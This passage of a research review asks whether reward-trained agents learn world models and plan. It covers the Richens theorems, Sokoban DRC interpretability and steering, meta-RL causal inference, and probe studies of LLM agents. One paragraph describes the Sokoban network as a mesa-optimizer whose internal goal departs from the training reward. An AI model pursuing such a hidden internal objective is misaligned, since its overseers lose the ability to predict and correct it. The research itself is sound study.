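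An agent with regret of up to 0.05 in expected utility may switch early or late, anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer's estimate of the leak probability will be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret, and that the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model contains enough information to choose a low-regret policy after such changes.

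Unlike the regret bounds for factored MDPs, this result requires the arrows to be causal. In the earlier example, an agent that still chooses well after someone disconnects the alarm cannot have learned a false arrow from the alarm to the damaged machine. It also cannot have learned the true arrows from ordinary records of alarms and damage without further assumptions, because the same records usually fit several causal graphs.

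### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. Here the agent's actions affect the state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state fully. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

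A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance.

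Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.2, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | Optimal agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.566 |
| 101 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| 1,001 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.057 |
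| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

Making the goals about 100 times as long reduces the bound by a factor of 10. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate on very long goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error falls faster than this bound, as a sum of two terms of order δ/√n and 1/n.

The agent can still know little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability.

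### Extracting the probabilities from the policy

The extraction procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of a robot's pushes. The robot's goal is to do either of the following:

- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot has to return to its starting position between pushes, but it has no deadline. Its first turn reveals which bet it prefers.

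| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

With ten pushes, an optimal robot first turns left at k = 3. The procedure subtracts one half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at k = 30, and the estimate would be 0.295. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4 with ten pushes, so the estimate would be between 0.15 and 0.35.

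The observer only has to ask for the robot's first action under each goal, so the robot never has to push the door. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push adds two subgoals and the first turn adds one. The observer can recover the whole transition model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. This version compares a run of successes with a run of failures. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities.

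| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The procedure still worked well for agents with a low average failure rate.

However, these agents were model-based. Each learned transition probabilities from random exploration and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model has one.

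Most of the error that remains with long goals probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each state-action pair about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the last row.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for an agent that cares only about the next step. Suppose such an agent wants a door open at the next step and presses the left of two buttons. This choice is optimal if the left button works with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.6, but also if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, or if both are 0.5. Even if the agent is optimal for every immediate goal, no procedure can use its policy to narrow down any transition probability.

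Longer goals reveal more because they let the observer compare the outcomes of one action with an adjustable threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Atari agents in the previous section, because each learned only to maximise the score in a single game. Those agents may contain accurate models, but their high scores don't prove that they do.

The two theorems also concern different kinds of model. Transition probabilities describe what the agent's own actions lead to, but not which parts of the state cause changes in others. An agent could know exactly how often each of its actions leads to an alarm and a damaged machine without knowing whether the alarm causes the damage. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

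### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

The 2024 theorem does not cover decisions that affect the environment, so it does not apply to most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the theorem to sequences of decisions in which actions affect the utility through the environment.

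In all these results, the agent receives a description of its goal or of the change in its environment. Yamin and colleagues study what an agent must keep in memory when it knows its goal but has to work out from experience which environment it is in.

An agent can't do well in two environments that require opposite actions at the same fork if it has the same goal and memory in both, because it will choose each action with the same probability. For example, suppose every good policy reaches the fork, a wrong turn there loses 0.5 in reward, and the agent loses at most 0.05 on average in either environment. It can then take the wrong turn at most 10% of the time in each. The theorem implies that the total variation distance between the distributions of its memory states in the two environments is at least 0.8, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The agent can use the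 same memory in environments that call for the same actions.

A second theorem is about recovering the transition probabilities from memory. It assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate each action's value for a set of special goals, whose values are averages over the next state. Most of the result follows from this assumption, because an agent that can estimate enough of these averages already has most of the information in a one-step model.

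Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees which arm it should reach, but in half of the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. They also trained a separate network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its action and internal state. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

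| Agent | Success rate | Prediction errors with internal state | Prediction errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers a window of three recent steps | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, but told about the controls | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

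The agent without memory did worse than a coin toss because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Among the agents that had to discover the controls, the most successful one did not have the most informative internal state. Good performance is therefore only a rough guide to how much of a model an observer can recover.

When an agent with memory first reached the fork, its internal state contained no usable information about the controls. After it had tried an arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the environment from its internal state at least 97% of the time. This supports the general idea, but it isn't a direct test of the theorem. An optimal agent that knew the controls would pass the fork only once, so the theorem concerns the first arrival. At that point, no agent in ForkWorld can know whether the controls are swapped, so none can meet the theorem's standard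 of performance.

### Whether a large table would be enough

The two main theorems show that an observer could recover a model from the agent's policy but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses one when it acts. A large enough lookup table could in principle meet the theorems' conditions.

The environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Extracting each one using bets on 50 trials requires the agent's first action for 50 values of k, or 100,000 entries for all of them. Another 400 entries could store how to get from each state to each other state. An agent that followed a table of these entries could achieve all the goals that the proof uses as well as any other agent could. The table would contain the transition model in the same way that a list of answers to "Is she taller than 150 cm?", "Is she taller than 151 cm?"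 and so on contains a person's height, even though the height itself isn't listed.

A table covering every possible goal would be impractically large. A single subgoal can specify any set of the 100 state–action pairs, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets before we combine subgoals into sequences. An agent that handles all these goals must generalise in some way, but the theorem doesn't require it to do so by planning.

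The 2024 theorem likewise covers infinitely many mixtures of interventions, so a finite table can't have an entry for each one, but it can come close by rounding. In the pump example, rounding q to the nearest 0.01 would lower expected utility by less than 0.01 on any decision.

Changing the environment, as in the rat maze, could distinguish such a table from a planner. If the door now always opens, a planner can update one probability, but an agent using the table must correct each affected entry separately. Changing the goal would not distinguish them, because the table already has an entry for each goal.

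This difference also matters for sample efficiency, which the theorems don't measure. They apply equally to an agent that learned from a thousand interactions and one that needed a billion. But they imply that an agent can't become this competent with less information than it takes to estimate the transition probabilities to the same accuracy. Without prior knowledge, for example, estimating a probability near 0.5 to within about 0.01 takes about 2,500 observations. A lookup-table learner could need far more, because it would have to learn 50 separate entries by trial and error, while a model-based learner estimates one number.

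Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem removes a key reason for preferring model-free methods, since a general agent can't avoid learning a model. But their result concerns what the trained agent contains, so it doesn't rule out using model-free training to produce such an agent.

### When reward favours thinking before acting

Unlike a table, which returns an answer immediately, a planner takes internal steps before it acts. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when training for reward alone would lead an agent to take such steps. They took up the question because language models had learned to write out long chains of reasoning when trained on mathematics problems with model-free reinforcement learning.

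Their "thought MDP" adds a set of thought states and thought actions to an ordinary MDP. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward, but it uses up a time step, so later rewards are discounted more. The policy depends on both the environment state and the thought state, so changing the thought state can change what the agent does next.

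Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action has a predictable effect on the thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can always reach some positive reward. If rewards could be negative, an agent might keep thinking to put off a penalty.

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never takes thought actions. An agent that would take k thought actions before an ordinary action could instead take the ordinary action immediately and receive the same rewards k steps sooner.

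Thinking can still help while the agent is learning. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions has two thought states. Its policy walks away from the goal in the initial thought state and towards it in the other. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent is three steps away. If it changes its thought state and then walks to the goal, the return is 0.9³, or 0.73. If it takes one step towards the goal without changing its thought state, its old policy then walks it away from the goal and it gets no reward. The agent therefore learns to change its thought state first in the first round of policy improvement. Later rounds improve the policy in the initial thought state, starting near the goal. After ten rounds, the agent walks straight to the goal without thinking, for a return of 0.9², or 0.81.

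Whether an agent learns to think depends on its starting policy. Hanna and Corrado prove that a round of policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if the existing policy earns more reward from the new thought state than from the current one. If the policy behaves the same in every thought state, thinking only causes delay, and the agent won't learn to do it.

The gain must also outweigh the delay. If the current thought state is worth 0.75 and another is worth 0.80, changing to it is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the agent acts without thinking. If a thought took a tenth as long as an ordinary action, the discount would be 0.9^0.1, or about 0.99, and changing would be worth 0.79. The model assumes that the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving.

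Pre-training can provide a suitable starting policy. A language model has learned from many kinds of text, so writing out intermediate steps may lead it to a better answer than it would give immediately. Hanna and Corrado report that open-source language models meet the conditions their theory requires. They also describe a toy task in which agents that were pre-trained on several tasks and given a set of thought actions learned from less data than agents that couldn't think.

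The proof that optimal agents never think assumes that the policy can store the best action for every state. An agent that meets too many situations to learn each one separately may keep benefiting from thinking. But a thought action in this model doesn't have to predict anything. In the corridor, it only switches the agent from a bad habit to a good one, so an agent can learn to think before acting without learning to plan by predicting consequences.

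## What is found inside agents trained only on reward

The theorems in the previous section show what an observer could extract from a capable agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to examine and alter its internals. The most detailed work of this kind is on a small neural network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by model-free training.

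### Extra computation before the first move

In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from Buesing and colleagues' experiments, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. An agent earned a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

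The network is called DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from move to move, so a computation can continue across several moves. The design includes no simulator or search procedure, and the training method is an ordinary policy gradient with a state-value baseline.

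The table gives the percentage of unseen levels that each network solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14 | 96 |
| Convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A (simulates moves with a learned model) | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM (has memory, but no board layout) | 5 | 74 |
| VIN (built to plan on grids) | 12 | 56 |

DRC learned much faster than the networks designed for planning, but VIN was faster at first in a simple navigation task that suits its built-in structure. After a million steps, VIN solved 80% of levels and DRC 30%, although DRC was slightly ahead after 10 million. As in the experiments with causal graphs, built-in structure helped when it matched the task.

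Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking for an agent that copes with new levels, learns from little data and does better with more time. To test the effect of time, they made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This gave the networks no new information, but DRC's performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a plain LSTM's did not improve.

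This evidence is indirect, because extra steps could also help a network that never evaluates future moves but needs several updates to build a useful description of the board.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC agent that they had trained on 250 million transitions. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that the network might store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

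- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Both concepts depend on the agent's future actions, so neither is visible on the board. Bush and colleagues tested for them with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers for each possible answer and pick the answer with the largest sum. Each main probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself.

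These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes given the board instead of the network's memory. Probes also given the eight surrounding squares did only slightly better, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Across a whole board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these routes as they grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues compare this process to bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends.

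These examples were chosen by hand, but a measurement over 1,000 episodes supports them. Holding the agent still for five steps gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks.

### Making the agent take the longer route

A network can contain information that has no effect on what it does, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the stored plans controlled behaviour by changing them. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding this list to the network's activations at a square pushes the network towards that answer for that square.

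Each level had a short route and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. In one type of level the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were for a box. The intervention added "never" to squares on the short route and marked the first step of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The control used random probe weights of similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent.

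| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, the whole stored plan switched to the new route. Results for the random interventions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but most of the gaps are large.

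This is good evidence that the stored plan guides the agent's actions. The test differs from the devaluation test in the rat experiments because it changes the plan rather than the value of the outcome. Bush and colleagues also show the agent revising its plan in levels where walls appear or disappear during play. This comes closer to testing whether the plan depends on predicted consequences, although it rests on individual examples.

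### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved when it first stood still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent benefited reliably from the extra steps only once the concepts were well formed, which happened within the first fifth of training. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because many abilities improve together during training, but it fits the results of the interventions.

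*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) gives a similar estimate for another DRC network. The benefit of eight extra thinking steps emerged within 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the network learned to solve them without the extra time. In Hanna and Corrado's thought MDP, thinking likewise stops being worthwhile once the agent has learned the best immediate action.

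The network also learned by itself to stand still for a few steps in some levels, and its plan changed faster during these pauses. Each pause slightly reduces the reward, so the extra computation was apparently useful enough for model-free training to reinforce pausing.

### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 memory channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. They inspected all of them by hand and found 59 "path channels", which store future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

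The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Weights that read the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, lengthen these routes. If "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where a pushed box would land. Backward kernels extend routes from the targets towards the boxes. Other, weaker kernels let a route turn.
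3. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop a route from continuing through a wall.
4. Where two routes compete for a square, the directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

The same kernels also allow a form of backtracking. If a route pushes a box right along a corridor that turns out to be a dead end, the wall produces a negative value at the end of the route. A backward kernel, which normally leads a route from a target back to a box, carries this negative value back along the corridor. This erases the last few moves, and a route that turns earlier can take over.

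These kernels contain part of a transition model. They encode how each push changes a box's position, with negative values marking impossible moves. The network applies the same kernels at every square, so what it learns about a push in one place also applies elsewhere, which would not happen in a lookup-table learner. This sharing between squares was built into the network's design, but training for reward determined what the shared weights encode.

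To check their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' values from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

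This evidence is stronger than evidence from a probe, because a probe can pick up information that is only correlated with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues used each method to try to change the agent's next move. Changing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe of box movement. For the agent's own movement, changing the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. They conclude that the probes gave some weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but did not control the agent's moves.

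Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers change the network's abilities predictably. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are short. After they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4 so that longer routes would stay intact, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained from different random starts.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Its internal measure of a good route differs from the training reward. Each step reduces the reward, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent tends to take short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could use this to make it take a longer one.

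These results all concern one type of puzzle, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent learns to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Causal inference learned from reward

The rules of Sokoban never change, so an agent can learn them once during training. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that had to work out new causal relationships in every episode. The researchers used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related problems until it is good at learning new ones. Model-free training sets the network's weights over many episodes, but within an episode the network learns only through changes in its memory.

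Each episode had five variables linked by a random causal graph. A variable's value was the sum of its direct causes, each multiplied by 1 or −1, plus a little noise. One variable was always hidden. The agent had four steps to gather information. The environment then set one variable to −5, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as a reward. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the agents on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even with their variables relabeled.

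The task tests whether an agent can distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. Suppose B equals −A plus noise, and A varies as much as the noise does. If we observe that B is −5, our best guess for A is 2.5. If the environment sets B to −5, A is still 0 on average, but an agent that relies on correlations would expect to get 2.5 from picking A.

| Condition | What the agent could do while gathering information | Compared with | Where it did better |
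|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | See cases in which a variable of its choice happened to equal 5 | The best possible use of correlations | When the variable set to −5 had causes of its own |
| Interventional | Set a variable of its choice to 5 | The observational agent | When a hidden variable confounded the relationship |
| Counterfactual | Set a variable, then answer about that same case with the same noise | The interventional agent | When several variables tied for the highest average value |

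In all three conditions, the advantage appeared where causal theory predicts it. The overall gain from interventions was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), but the gain was clear in the confounded cases (p = 0.00001). Agents that chose which variable to examine also did better than agents that examined variables at random, so training had taught them to run useful experiments.

The counterfactual result is statistically clear (p = 0.00002), but the gain in reward may be small. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If two variables have the same mean and independent noise, knowing the noise in advance raises the expected reward by only about 0.06, whereas an intervention can change a variable by 5 or more.

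In the counterfactual condition, the environment reused the noise from the previous case and rewarded the agent for the correct hindsight answer. Like the paired data for Kim and colleagues' bandit models, this training requires a simulator that can replay the same noise.

The trained agents were very sample-efficient on new graphs, needing only four steps to learn about each one, but acquiring this ability took ten million training steps on batches of 1,024 environments. That much training is worthwhile only if an agent will face many problems like those it trained on. The experiment shows that model-free training can produce causal inference, but it provides little evidence about planning a sequence of actions, because the reward depended on a single final choice.

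Dasgupta and colleagues gave their agents ready-made actions for setting variables. A robot has only motor commands and must learn which sequences of them change one thing without changing the rest. In *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, Lansdell (2020) applied meta-learning to this kind of setting, where the agent also had to find the causal variables in complex observations. What the agent learned transferred to tasks that required it to infer causes by watching.

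### Hindsight from examples in a prompt

Sequence models, the type of network behind language models, can also learn to answer hindsight questions from examples in their input, without changing their weights. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) tested this with number problems. Each input lists pairs of x and y that follow a rule such as y = 2x + noise, then gives a question about what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different. If the pair is x = 3 and y = 7, the noise is 1, so with x = 5 the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The multiplier changes from one input to the next, so the network has to estimate it from the examples.

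A transformer built like GPT-2 had the lowest error and needed the fewest examples, though three types of recurrent network also learned the task. Without attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier in the input, a transformer did no better than always guessing the average. Spreading the same number of attention heads over more layers reduced the error, as did more varied training data.

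Miller and colleagues trained these networks directly on the correct counterfactual answers, not on reward. In the main experiment the noise was always additive, so the networks never had to infer which of several causal models was right. The result shows that common architectures can carry out the three steps of a counterfactual. This makes it more plausible that an agent could learn them, but training on reward may not require it to.

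### Values that do not decide the action

An agent can also have useful information about consequences and fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models acting as agents, GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In one task, the model had to cross a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the four adjacent squares. The models often went back and forth between the same squares, even when they had seen that the way was blocked.

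Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to read how good each move was, measured by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. They then compared the probe's top-ranked move with the model's. For the results in the last column, they used the probe's ranking to adjust the model's internal state as it acted.

| Model | Only the probe was right | Only the model was right | Mazes solved, before and after adjustment |
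|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% |

In a simulated online shop, the probe alone was right in 40% to 44% of decisions and the model alone in 8% to 13%.

Part of this gap comes from the method, because the probe learned from the correct answers and may combine facts about walls and distances that the model never combines. But the probe also ranked moves correctly when the agent had to take a detour, where a simple rule based on distance to the goal fails.

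The interventions are more informative. Pushing the model's internal state in the direction identified by the probe had little consistent effect on its choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how the internal state differs between situations where the actions have different values, and pushed along that difference instead. This changed the model's preferences more reliably, especially in later layers, and produced the improvements in the table. In the grid task, however, they also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the best-scoring valid move, which could account for some of the gain.

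These language models had no reward training on the two tasks, whereas DRC trained only on Sokoban. The directions that probes found in DRC did steer the agent. This difference suggests that training on a task's reward may connect a network's information about consequences to its actions, but the two kinds of network differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### High reward with a poor world model

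Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether agents with an explicit world model plan with accurate predictions. They used three simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They gave each world model a starting point and a recorded series of actions, and had it predict the following states without seeing them. They then scored how closely its predictions matched the internal states it formed when it did see what happened, with 100% meaning a perfect match.

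In the pole task, TD-MPC2's predictions scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received the exact positions and velocities, but only 29.6% when it learned from images. DreamerV3's predictions scored 95.2% and 63.8%, respectively. Both agents could still solve tasks when their predictions were very inaccurate. Adding the true velocities to TD-MPC2's images raised its prediction score to 80.8% but changed its reward little, so its success evidently didn't depend much on the accuracy of these predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the agents may rely on task-specific shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks may hold information that makes up for the errors.

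LeWM, which learns its world model without reward and chooses actions only by planning with it, had no such support. When it worked from images, its predictions scored 96.7% after ten steps, but it earned a reward of 151, compared with 757 when it received the exact state. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps, so even small errors have time to build up.

The test used random actions to cover a wide range of situations, so the models may be more accurate in the situations that the trained agents normally meet. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples and do not claim that all world models fail in this way. Still, together with the Sokoban studies, the results show that the labels "model-free" and "model-based" are a poor guide to how an agent chooses actions. DRC is classed as model-free but builds plans with a partial model, and TD-MPC2, a model-based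 agent, can succeed when its predictions are poor.

### Sample efficiency and planning in the same experiment

To learn whether sample efficiency or causal structure makes planning more likely, researchers would have to vary one of them and then measure planning. Guez and colleagues came closest when they trained DRC and a smaller version of it on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. But they measured levels solved and did not look for plans inside the networks. They also treated data efficiency as a sign of planning, so their results can't show whether it causes planning.

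DRC, whose memory matches the board, learned quickly and improved when given extra computation, while LSTMs without this layout learned slowly and did not improve. This could be because the structure that speeds up learning also encourages planning, because planning itself speeds up learning, or because a memory shaped like the board makes each of them easier independently. However, the LSTM tested with extra computation was smaller than the one in the table of learning speeds.

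In later studies, Bush and colleagues followed one agent through training and left the effects of network design and environment dynamics to future work, while Dasgupta and colleagues varied the causal information available to their agents but measured causal inference, not planning. No experiment in this section varied how much causal structure a learner could exploit and then tested for planning in trained agents matched for performance. Without that matching, an agent that solves more levels may show clearer plans simply because it is better at the game.

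## Does efficient causal learning make planning by consequences more likely?

With no direct experiment to go on, the case for a link between causal learning and planning rests mainly on an argument with four steps:

1. Experience is limited.
2. Agents that learn how their actions cause outcomes need less of it.
3. Designers, or the training process itself, therefore favour such agents.
4. An agent that has a causal model will use it to choose its actions.

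Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make the closest published version of this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They write that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data, and that it matters most in tasks where results come long after the actions. They therefore expect developers to build networks that can support planning, and training to push those networks towards it. Their argument doesn't mention causal models. They assume that the last stage of training is model-free, so any planner would have to develop inside the network, and they leave open how much current networks plan.

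### When experience is cheap

Experience is limited for a robot that wears out or a doctor treating patients, but much less so for an agent in a fast simulator. Causal learners also only sometimes need less of it, because the savings depend on assumptions about the environment. The most sample-efficient Atari agents don't use a causal graph, so a designer who wants to save experience has other options.

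Even if causal learning reduces the number of interactions an agent needs, the reduction may not justify the extra computation. If a simple learner needs ten times as many interactions as a causal one, but the causal one takes 20 times as long to process each interaction, the causal learner spends twice as long on processing overall.

| | Simple learner | Causal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions needed | 10 million | 1 million |
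| Computation per interaction | 1 ms | 20 ms |
| Total time on a robot (1 second per interaction) | 116 days | 12 days |
| Total time in a simulator (0.1 ms per interaction) | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

The designer of the robot would choose the causal learner, and the designer of the simulated agent would choose the simple one.

A designer can also compare two learning algorithms by how much experience they use, but gradient descent only adjusts the weights of one network to increase reward, without accounting for the experience used so far. Training directly rewards sample efficiency only when the agent has to learn something new in every episode, like the causal graphs in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that learns from fewer steps then earns more reward within the episode.

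Agents can also learn to plan when experience is plentiful, as the Sokoban networks did over many millions of simulated steps. They trained on far too many different levels to memorise a solution to each, which may be a more important reason for planning than a shortage of data.

### A model that only trains the policy

The last step of the argument fails if an agent uses its model only during training, as in the background planning described earlier, and then acts from the trained policy alone. We could then delete the model without changing the agent's actions.

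Designers have a reason to build agents that do all their planning in advance. In a review of human and animal decision-making, Kool et al. (2018) explain that a model-based strategy can adapt to a new goal without relearning the whole model, but always takes more time and resources than looking up stored values. Planning in advance may therefore be better for an agent that has to respond within a few milliseconds.

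However, a policy that never consults an external model may still have learned to plan internally, as the Sokoban networks did.

### Two players with the same moves

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, applying the rules to search every continuation from the current board and assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up the board in a large table that lists the moves minimax would choose. Both players make the same moves, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play.

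Suppose we reverse the rule for winning, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. Given the new rule, the minimax player still plays perfectly. The table player still fills the third square when it has two marks in a row, and so it loses. Shah concludes that calling an agent goal-directed is useful because it helps us predict what the agent will do in new circumstances.

It would not be hard to extend the table to pass the test too. Tic-tac-toe has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 board arrangements, so a table covering each arrangement under both rules would need at most 39,366 entries. Changing the rules can therefore show that an agent relies on a table only if neither its designer nor its training prepared the table for that change.

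One could object that planning did take place, because someone had to work out the moves in the table. A reply in the discussion below Shah's post accepts that some goal was used to choose the table's behaviour, but adds that this goal need not be inside the AI system. The person who fills in the table does the planning, just as a training process can plan with a model and produce a policy that doesn't plan.

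### Are model-free agents just creatures of habit?

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares model-based learning to what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour, and model-free learning to habit. In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Adam Shimi (2020) proposed that the same distinction might also describe the difference between the tic-tac-toe players. The minimax player is like a rat with a map of the maze, and the table player is like a rat that has only learned which turns lead to a reward.

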